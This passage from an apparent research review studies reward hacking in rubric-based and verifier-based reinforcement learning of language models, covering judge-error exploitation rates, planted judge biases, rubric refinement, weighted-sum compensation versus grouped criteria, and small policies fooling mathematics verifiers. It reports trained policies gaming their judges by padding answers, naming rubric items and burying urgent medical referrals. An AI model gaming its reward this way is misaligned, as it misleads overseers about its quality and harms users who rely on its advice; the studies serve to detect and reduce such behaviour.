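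To follow the judge's errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits).

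If the judge newly accepts criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 9 of those 20, the exploitation rate is 45%. This is probably an underestimate, because a criterion is left out of the numerator if even one panel model accepts it.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend. A rising rate can mean that the policy is finding more errors to exploit or that it has fewer genuine improvements left to make. The rate also leaves out criteria that the policy has stopped meeting, so it can't show whether overall quality is falling.

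The panel's scores levelled off and fell slightly at most. In training with the weak judge, the medical score rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 between steps 250 and 350, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. The science score rose from 0.302 to 0.357 at step 250 and was 0.353 at step 450. With 300 test prompts in each domain, the medical dip is weak evidence of a decline, and the science dip is too small to count as evidence.

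HealthBench gives firmer evidence for the medical runs because it uses 1,000 prompts, criteria written by physicians and a different judge, GPT-4.1. In training with the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, which doesn't match the scores they list. In training with the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

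Training with GPT-4o-mini and RubricHub rubrics thus led to a collapse on science in one experiment and a plateau in the other. Yang and colleagues tested on rubrics from outside the training collection, while the panel scored new prompts with the same kind of rubrics used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also used an older policy, limited answers to 2,000 tokens and added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Neither group varied these settings one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

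They repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies reached higher panel scores. The panel score peaked at step 250 for the original policy and step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy, but the 32-billion-parameter policy scored best at step 400, its last checkpoint. Judge errors made up a growing share of that policy's new credits, yet its quality had not started to fall, though it may have done so with more training.

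All these results depend on the panel being a better marker than the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on passes and on fails and is scored here out of 100. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the strong judge is as good as the panel and the weak one is only a little worse. But the answers came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against these judges. A judge can score nearly as well as other judges on ordinary answers and still do much worse on answers that training has adapted to its errors.

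### The errors that policies exploit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion but the whole panel rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 describe the logic of each mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. The judge in the earlier antibiotics example makes this kind of error when it counts one warning sign as two. In most of these cases, the criterion required both A and B, and the answer had only one of them. This happened even though every judge was instructed to accept a criterion only if the answer met all its parts.

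In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. It might accept "see a doctor if the fever lasts" for a criterion that also requires the reason for seeing one. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, or it made a related claim that the judge treated as equivalent.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. A more accurate judge therefore reduces the number of these errors, but it does not address faults that the rubric omits. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges working without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

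### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows beforehand which errors a judge will make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding an error of their own. (They are a separate team from the Wang who studied judges of school mathematics.) Their environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

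proxy reward = clean score + α × b.

The clean score is an ordinary rubric score from a language model. A second judge checks for one chosen feature, and b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The weight α was 0.5 in the main runs. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

The clean score stays in the reward, so the policy can collect the bonus without giving up quality. But if adding the feature lowers the clean score by less than 0.5, the total reward still rises. The four features were particular words, a tone marked by blessing phrases, self-praise (such as "this response fully meets your needs") and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues tried each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for eight runs in total.

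Hacking appeared in six of the eight cases, where the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. It did not appear with the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the layout bonus on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because these features are so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed much longer to find them.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures had both passed their thresholds. The measures were the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. The final column below gives each trained model's score on a related benchmark (IFBench for VerInstruct, and HealthBench itself for HealthBench).

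| Task and planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The untrained policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All six hacked models scored lower than the models trained without a planted bias, and four scored lower than the untrained policy. The other two, trained on HealthBench with the words and tone biases, lost most of the gain from training but not all of it.

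The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, divides the odds of finding the feature in a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) by the odds of finding it in any other answer. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality, and a lower ratio means it is more common in bad answers. Within each task, hacking started sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality also reinforces a feature that often accompanies good answers. The pattern held when they changed α to 0.3 or 1.0, but it rests on six combinations of task and bias.

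The policy's use of a feature seems to grow more slowly when the feature is harder to produce. In five of the six runs, use grew by at least 40% over the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was the run with the layout bias. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%.

CHERRL shows that a single fault in the judge is enough to produce the divergence. It is weaker evidence of how severe the divergence will be with a real judge, because a bonus of 0.5 for one surface feature is much larger and more reliable than the gain from a mistaken verdict on one of 30 criteria. The clean judge is also a language model with its own biases, so a steady clean score doesn't guarantee steady quality.

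### Can better rubrics postpone the fall?

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the main evidence in favour of rubrics. It reports that rubric rewards "substantially mitigate reward over-optimization", provided that the rubrics can separate excellent answers from very good ones. A theorem in the paper justifies focusing on the best answers, and the experiments test a procedure for writing such rubrics.

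GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compares two candidate answers from other models and adds or rewrites criteria to capture how they differ. In the repeated version, the current rubric is used to score a pool of candidates in each round, and GPT-4.1 revises the rubric again by comparing the two highest-scoring answers.

One medical prompt in the paper describes a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two good answers each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. GPT-4.1 found that only one of them called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, and added this as a criterion. With this and other changes, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

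The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, was trained with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. The first gold measure was how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The second was the score on a professional benchmark, HealthBench for medicine and PRBench for finance. On health prompts, training with the first rubric gave a win rate of 21.7% and a HealthBench score of 0.300. Refining the rubric over four rounds, with candidates from a pool of 16 strong models, raised these to 34.4% and 0.351.

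Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer to see when quality would fall. With the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on only one pair, the win rate and benchmark score peaked early and dropped quickly in both medicine and finance. With the repeatedly refined rubrics, both measures stayed high for much longer, but over-optimisation still appeared late in training.

Refinement made the rubrics somewhat better at telling strong answers apart. In pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the one GPT-4.1 preferred scored higher 40.3% of the time under the initial rubrics and 47.9% under the refined ones. Ties counted as errors, so 50% is not the chance baseline. On pairs of weaker answers from the untrained policy, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

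### Do these findings conflict?

With unrefined rubrics, Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality that Yang and colleagues later found. Refined rubrics delayed this pattern, so the two results don't conflict.

The rubrics are the most likely reason for the delay, because Zhang and colleagues changed them but kept the policy and training judge the same. RubricHub's rubrics are also machine-written, and according to Yang and colleagues, many of their criteria are general templates, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A policy that learns an easy way to satisfy such a template can collect the reward on every prompt where it appears. Refinement adds criteria specific to the prompt, which are harder to meet with a stock phrase.

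Training length can't be compared directly across the three experiments. Yang and colleagues ran 600 steps, or about 1.3 passes through the data, with a learning rate of one in a million. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes at about four times that rate. Zhang and colleagues made two passes through most of their datasets at ten times Yang and colleagues' rate, then trained for longer to produce their curves. A "late" peak in one experiment could therefore come after less optimisation than an "early" peak in another. None of the three groups plotted its curves against KL divergence, which would have given them a common, if imperfect, scale.

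The gold measures differ too. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rate. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup, following the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues, so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the final judge would not affect the comparison. But the win rate can't measure quality that GPT-4.1 can't detect. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are a more independent check, and the HealthBench scores rose and fell in the same way, so the choice of gold measure is unlikely to explain the delay.

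The claim that rubrics over-optimise less than preference reward models has much weaker support. Zhang and colleagues trained preference reward models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer in each pair, but they reported only the results at the end of training, which can't show whether the policy peaked early and declined or never scored any higher. With a reward model trained on the untrained policy's own answers, the policy reached a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. This beat the first rubric on win rate and matched it on HealthBench, and only the refined rubrics were clearly better on both. A proper comparison would require training the same policy on each kind of reward and recording the same gold score throughout.

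## What does adding up separate criteria contribute to the failure?

Even if the judge made no mistakes for a policy to exploit, a weighted sum would still let the policy make up for one missed criterion by meeting several easier ones. This compensation does little harm when each criterion is a separate merit, such as a clear definition or a good example, but it can do a lot of harm when one criterion covers the decision the user depends on and the others are extras.

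### How the worse answer can score higher

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever of 38.5°C. At that age, a doctor should see the baby the same day. A short answer tells the parent this and lists the signs of serious illness. A long answer lists the same signs and gives thorough advice on home care, but never tells the parent to have the baby examined. With an invented rubric, a judge that makes no mistakes would mark them like this:

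| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists signs of serious illness | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives advice on feeding | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives advice on clothing and room temperature | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.58** | **0.62** |

The decision has twice the weight of any other criterion, but the answer without it scores higher because the three pieces of home-care advice have a combined weight of 11. Giving the decision a weight of 12 would reverse the ranking here, but a rubric with 30 criteria gives a policy many more ways to make up the lost points. GRPO can make this worse, because if every answer in a group misses the decision, only the easier criteria separate their scores, so only those criteria affect what the policy learns from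 that prompt.

The written weights may not determine how much each criterion counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't, so criteria on which the judge is more decisive count for more. Equalising the gaps can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did so using the true labels, the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

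### Coverage rises while appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with such a sum as the reward, using RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 GRPO steps and ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the training judge. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, which uses criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. These criteria check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

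Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both, so the opposite trends come from differences in what the criteria measure.

In repeat runs with a checkpoint every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, and it ended at 23.8. This is reward hacking without the initial rise that over-optimisation in the strict sense requires. The result also depends on the choice of gold score. Mahmoud and colleagues used the ordinary HealthBench score as an outside check on quality, and by that measure this training succeeded.

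After training, the policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times their previous length. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of them requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the policy did advise calling 911, but only after more than 2,000 characters. An answer like this can meet a criterion that requires a referral and still fail the user, so compensation isn't the whole explanation.

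The direction of the change is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced measure), but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The loss in appropriateness was only 8.2 points when measured with Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge.

### What the reward encourages before training

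In a weighted sum, the credit for meeting a criterion depends on its weight, not its difficulty. A language model can easily remind someone to drink water, but deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that the model may not reliably have. If the two criteria have equal weights, a policy can raise its expected reward more easily by including the reminder than by improving its decisions about emergency care.

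To test this incentive without training a model, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a concrete item from the rubric without analysing it added 7.3 points, but naming only the general topic added nothing. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points because no criterion forbade it. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it (1.1 points). If these effects add up, an answer that loses its key recommendation and gains one named item would score about 6 points higher than the original.

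### Making criteria count together

With conjunctive grouping, an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the fever example, the first two criteria could form a group about getting care, with a weight of 15, and the other three a group about home care, with a weight of 11. The short answer then scores 15/26, or 0.58, and the long one 11/26, or 0.42. But the rule is strict, so an answer that sends the baby to a doctor but omits both the warning signs and the home-care advice would score zero.

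The effect on incentives follows from a short calculation. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

E[R] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / W,

so the marginal value of criterion i, the slope of the expected reward with respect to pᵢ, is wᵢ/W. It doesn't depend on whether the answer meets any other criterion.

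Now put criterion i in a group with combined weight Wₖ. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, the probability that the whole group holds is the product of their probabilities. The group contributes Wₖ/W times that product to the expected reward, so the marginal value becomes

(Wₖ / W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in the group).

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria in four groups of five. Under a weighted sum, the marginal value of each criterion is always 0.05. If a group instead earns credit only when all five of its criteria are met, the marginal value of each is 0.016 when the policy meets each of the other four half the time, and 0.164 when it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore removes most of the reward for meeting an easy criterion in isolation and greatly increases the reward for meeting the last criterion in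 a nearly complete group.

Treating the criteria as independent is a simplification, because a long answer tends to meet many of them at once. The training runs also don't confirm the formula's most distinctive prediction. Policies did learn to complete groups missing only one criterion more often than groups missing several, but they also did so under the weighted sum.

In ProRubric, the method the paper proposes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups before training and rewrites each group as one description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition under which an answer earns nothing for that group, whatever else it contains. The training judge then gives one verdict per group.

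ProRubric prevents success on some criteria from making up for failure on others in the same group, but success in one group can still make up for failure in another. In one training prompt, a user reported neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The prompt's 32 criteria were sorted into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the emergency group, but still earns 174/233, or 0.75, if it passes the other three.

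When the original criteria were grouped with their wording unchanged, editing an untrained answer to name an item no longer raised its reward (−0.3 points). With ProRubric, adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. But deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.8 points with the grouped criteria and 2.2 with ProRubric. Many untrained answers probably failed the relevant group already, so the deletion could not lower their score for that group. At least at the start of training, grouping seems to work more by removing the reward for padding than by penalising a missed decision.

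### How much appropriateness returned

The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy with several versions of the reward. All trained figures are averages over three runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
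| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria is the cleanest test because it keeps their wording. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and each of its three runs scored higher than every weighted-sum run. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, reaching 36.8, still far below the untrained model. The untrained model's short, cautious answers miss most of what coverage measures, though, so its higher score here doesn't make it the better adviser overall.

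All-or-nothing groups of criteria don't seem to be essential. The version with one overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues had also tried, did as well as ProRubric. In the successful versions, no criterion earns credit on its own. But a judge giving an overall rating can also mark down padding or bad advice that no criterion mentions, so this result is less clean evidence about the effect of letting some criteria compensate for others. Putting all the criteria in a single group left about two-thirds of GRPO groups with identical rewards for every response, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

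Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give further reason for caution about strict rules. They object to giving credit for a criterion when the answer has failed its precondition, such as credit for using evidence when the facts are wrong. Removing that credit completely scored 54.6 on 500 HealthBench prompts, compared with 56.7 for a weighted sum. Reducing it according to how strongly the criteria depend on each other scored 62.9. These are rubric scores, so they don't show what happened to appropriateness.

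Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, also criticise weighted sums for treating gains as "mutually compensatory". In their system for questions about images, failing any essential criterion makes the whole reward zero. Training with this system gave better average results than training on answer-checking alone, but the system also changed other parts of the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much this rule contributed.

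### Controls for length, judge and data

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause. However, the test does not rule out length, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the policy had almost stopped learning.

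To check the judge that measured appropriateness, the researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna mark the answers. Its scores were lower throughout but followed the same pattern: 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the weighted sum and 22.4 for the grouped original criteria. All these runs used the same training judge, Doubao-lite, so we can't tell from them how much a more accurate one would have helped. Its mistakes may well have contributed to the failure, since it accepted 27.5% of the physician criteria against DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdict before training and about 45% after.

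Fine-tuning the same model on example answers released with RubricHub, without any reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data alone did not cause the fall. Each example was the highest-scoring of six samples under the rubric, so light selection by rubric score is compatible with appropriate answers.

### The case for missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier offered a different explanation, that rubrics list what an answer should contain but leave out most of the ways it can go wrong. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing the untrained model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge, which gave relatively few wrong verdicts. Three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

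The judges without a rubric also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges were not entirely neutral, because they were instructed to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several errors. The overall preference therefore depends partly on how much one thinks extra errors and padding should matter.

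Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what they rewarded. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, held 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid something held only 8.6%. During training, answers met more of the presence criteria, up from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly fewer of the other type, down from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

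Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. On the same prompt, checkpoints whose answers met more presence criteria tended to give longer answers with more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and ran each configuration only once.

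They found a weaker version of the pattern on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and prohibitions, and they suggest this better balance may explain the smaller effect. But the policy was trained on RubricHub's rubrics, and the judges giving these ratings saw no rubric, so the smaller effect is more likely to come from the prompts.

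### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Both explanations fit long, padded answers and a preference for the untrained model among judges without a rubric. Separating them requires changing the aggregation while keeping the criteria fixed, or adding a missing criterion while keeping the aggregation fixed, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did both.

If missing criteria were the only problem, grouping the existing ones word for word should not have helped, yet it recovered about a third of the loss. If compensation were the only problem, adding one more criterion to the sum should have done little. The researchers added one that asked the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness then changed as follows:

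| Aggregation | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion raised the score by 6 to 8 points under every kind of aggregation, and replacing the weighted sum with either alternative raised it by 9 to 11 points, with or without the added criterion. The missing criterion and the weighted sum therefore both contribute to the failure, and fixing one doesn't remove the need to fix the other. Even with the best combination, the trained model scored 10 points below the untrained one.

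The size of the added criterion's effect needs some caution because the criterion is nearly the same as the physician criteria that measure appropriateness, and it had as much weight as an average ProRubric group. It also mostly penalised length. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained answers, 81.7% after the researchers added rubric terms, and only 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements, so its own gain does not come purely from aggregation.

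### Where the collapse did not occur

The researchers also trained policies on science, dialogue and writing. They scored answers to 200 prompts in each domain on four general criteria: answering the main request first, suiting the user's situation, avoiding redundant material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how editing answers from the untrained policies changed the weighted-sum reward.

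| Domain | Appropriateness change, weighted sum | Appropriateness change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Writing improved under the weighted sum, and two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained policy in nearly every decided comparison. Dialogue became somewhat less appropriate, mostly because of redundant material, but both judges still tended to prefer the trained policy. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, and they disagreed about science.

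The reward for merely naming things was largest in medicine, which also had the largest fall. In science, where the criteria require specific derivations, naming an item earned nothing, and the policy had to add real content. Grouping the original science criteria or using them for one overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria mattered there as well as grouping them.

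The incentives don't explain the results for writing, where unrequested material earned nearly as much as in medicine but appropriateness rose. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. The rubrics also differ between domains. Science questions have about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while those in the other domains have 27 to 32 positively weighted criteria. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

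Letting a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another can be appropriate when the user wants breadth. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings, the weighted sum scored 62.9. ProRubric scored lower, at 61.1, because its policy sometimes left out niche cases.

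## What happens when a model is trained against a generative verifier?

Policies learn to exploit generative verifiers much as they exploit rubric judges, but the gold score does not always rise at first. In experiments with small models on school mathematics, verifiers accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In two experiments with more capable policies, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

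### Small models and one-word judges

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Wang first trained both on 2,000 worked solutions. The smaller model then solved 33% of 200 test problems, and the larger one solved 61%.

Eight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters served as judges. They saw no reference answer, and the reward was the judge's calibrated probability of "Yes". At each GRPO step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each, and trained for 150 to 250 steps. The table shows averages over runs, on the test problems:

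| Judge | Policy | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at step 150 | Accepted at start | Accepted at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 11% | 60% | 91% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 33% | 30% | 60% | 88% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
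| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 21% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 61% | 44% | 65% | 93% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 61% | 46.5% | not logged | not logged |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in every combination of policy and judge for which Wang logged it. Accuracy showed no net change with the Qwen 7B judge and collapsed with the weakest judges. By the end of training with the OLMo 1B judge, the smaller policy solved only 2% of the problems, while the judge accepted nearly all its answers.

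The largest gain in any combination's average accuracy at any point in training was 3.7 points, about one standard error for a test of 200 problems. It was also the best of more than 20 readings, so chance could easily account for it. However, single runs gained up to 8.5 points, and Wang did not formally test whether the average gains were negligible, so a small improvement remains possible.

### A rise that was mostly sharpening

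The answers the policies wrote during training seem to contradict these results. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the accuracy of these answers rose early and then fell, as in over-optimisation. Where the smaller policy's accuracy rose, it went from about 22% to a peak of between 29% and 47%.

These training answers came from random sampling, in which the model draws each token according to its probability. The test answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Wang compared the two methods after 50 training steps with the Qwen 3B judge. Sampled accuracy had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. Greedy accuracy had changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

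Training made the policies' sampled answers more like their most probable ones, which Wang calls sharpening. After those 50 steps, sampled accuracy was about 28% for the smaller policy and 57% for the larger. Wang remeasured greedy decoding for this comparison, and it scored 31% and 58% before training. A developer who samples answers would see an improvement from training, but greedy decoding would have given roughly the same accuracy without any reinforcement learning.

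### Could the policies have learned anything?

Flat accuracy is evidence against a judge only if a correct reward would have done better. Wang therefore repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, in two runs of 150 steps for each policy. Greedy accuracy on 500 test problems rose by 5.4 points for the larger policy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and by 2.2 points for the smaller one (−1.5 to 5.9).

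The judges' rewards therefore caused the larger policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is weak evidence about how good they are. But its accuracy collapsed under the weaker judges and not under correct rewards, which suggests that the weaker judges' rewards caused the collapse.

Wang does not call this over-optimisation, because accuracy never detectably rose before it fell, so there is no peak to locate. The runs measure how fast and how far training exploits errors that the judges were already making. Before training, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers.

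Most of the wrong answers the verifiers accepted later were fluent, ordinary-looking solutions. The Qwen 7B judge gave a score of 0.82 to one that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In the 11 combinations where the judge was at least as large as the policy, accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than rejected ones, so these policies were not raising their scores by padding their answers, which they often did with rubrics. In other experiments, policies have collapsed to content-free answers that verifiers accept.

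### When the policy is its own judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with a different training method. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem, judged them without a reference answer, and then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made it answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94% of its test answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

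A short calculation explains why weak policies are the most exposed. Let A be the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − A)F − A × M.

This gap can't exceed 1 − A, because only wrong answers can fool the judge. At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured one of 74. When the policies reasoned before answering, their initial accuracy was 76–88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

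Models did not always exploit the judge, even when they could have. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, without a detectable change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A single run can therefore be misleading about how safe a judge is.

### Experiments in which the gold score rose first

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that true accuracy rose and then fell during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw no reference answer but could reason before giving its verdict. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. These runs were the baseline for testing whether debate reduces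 reward hacking.

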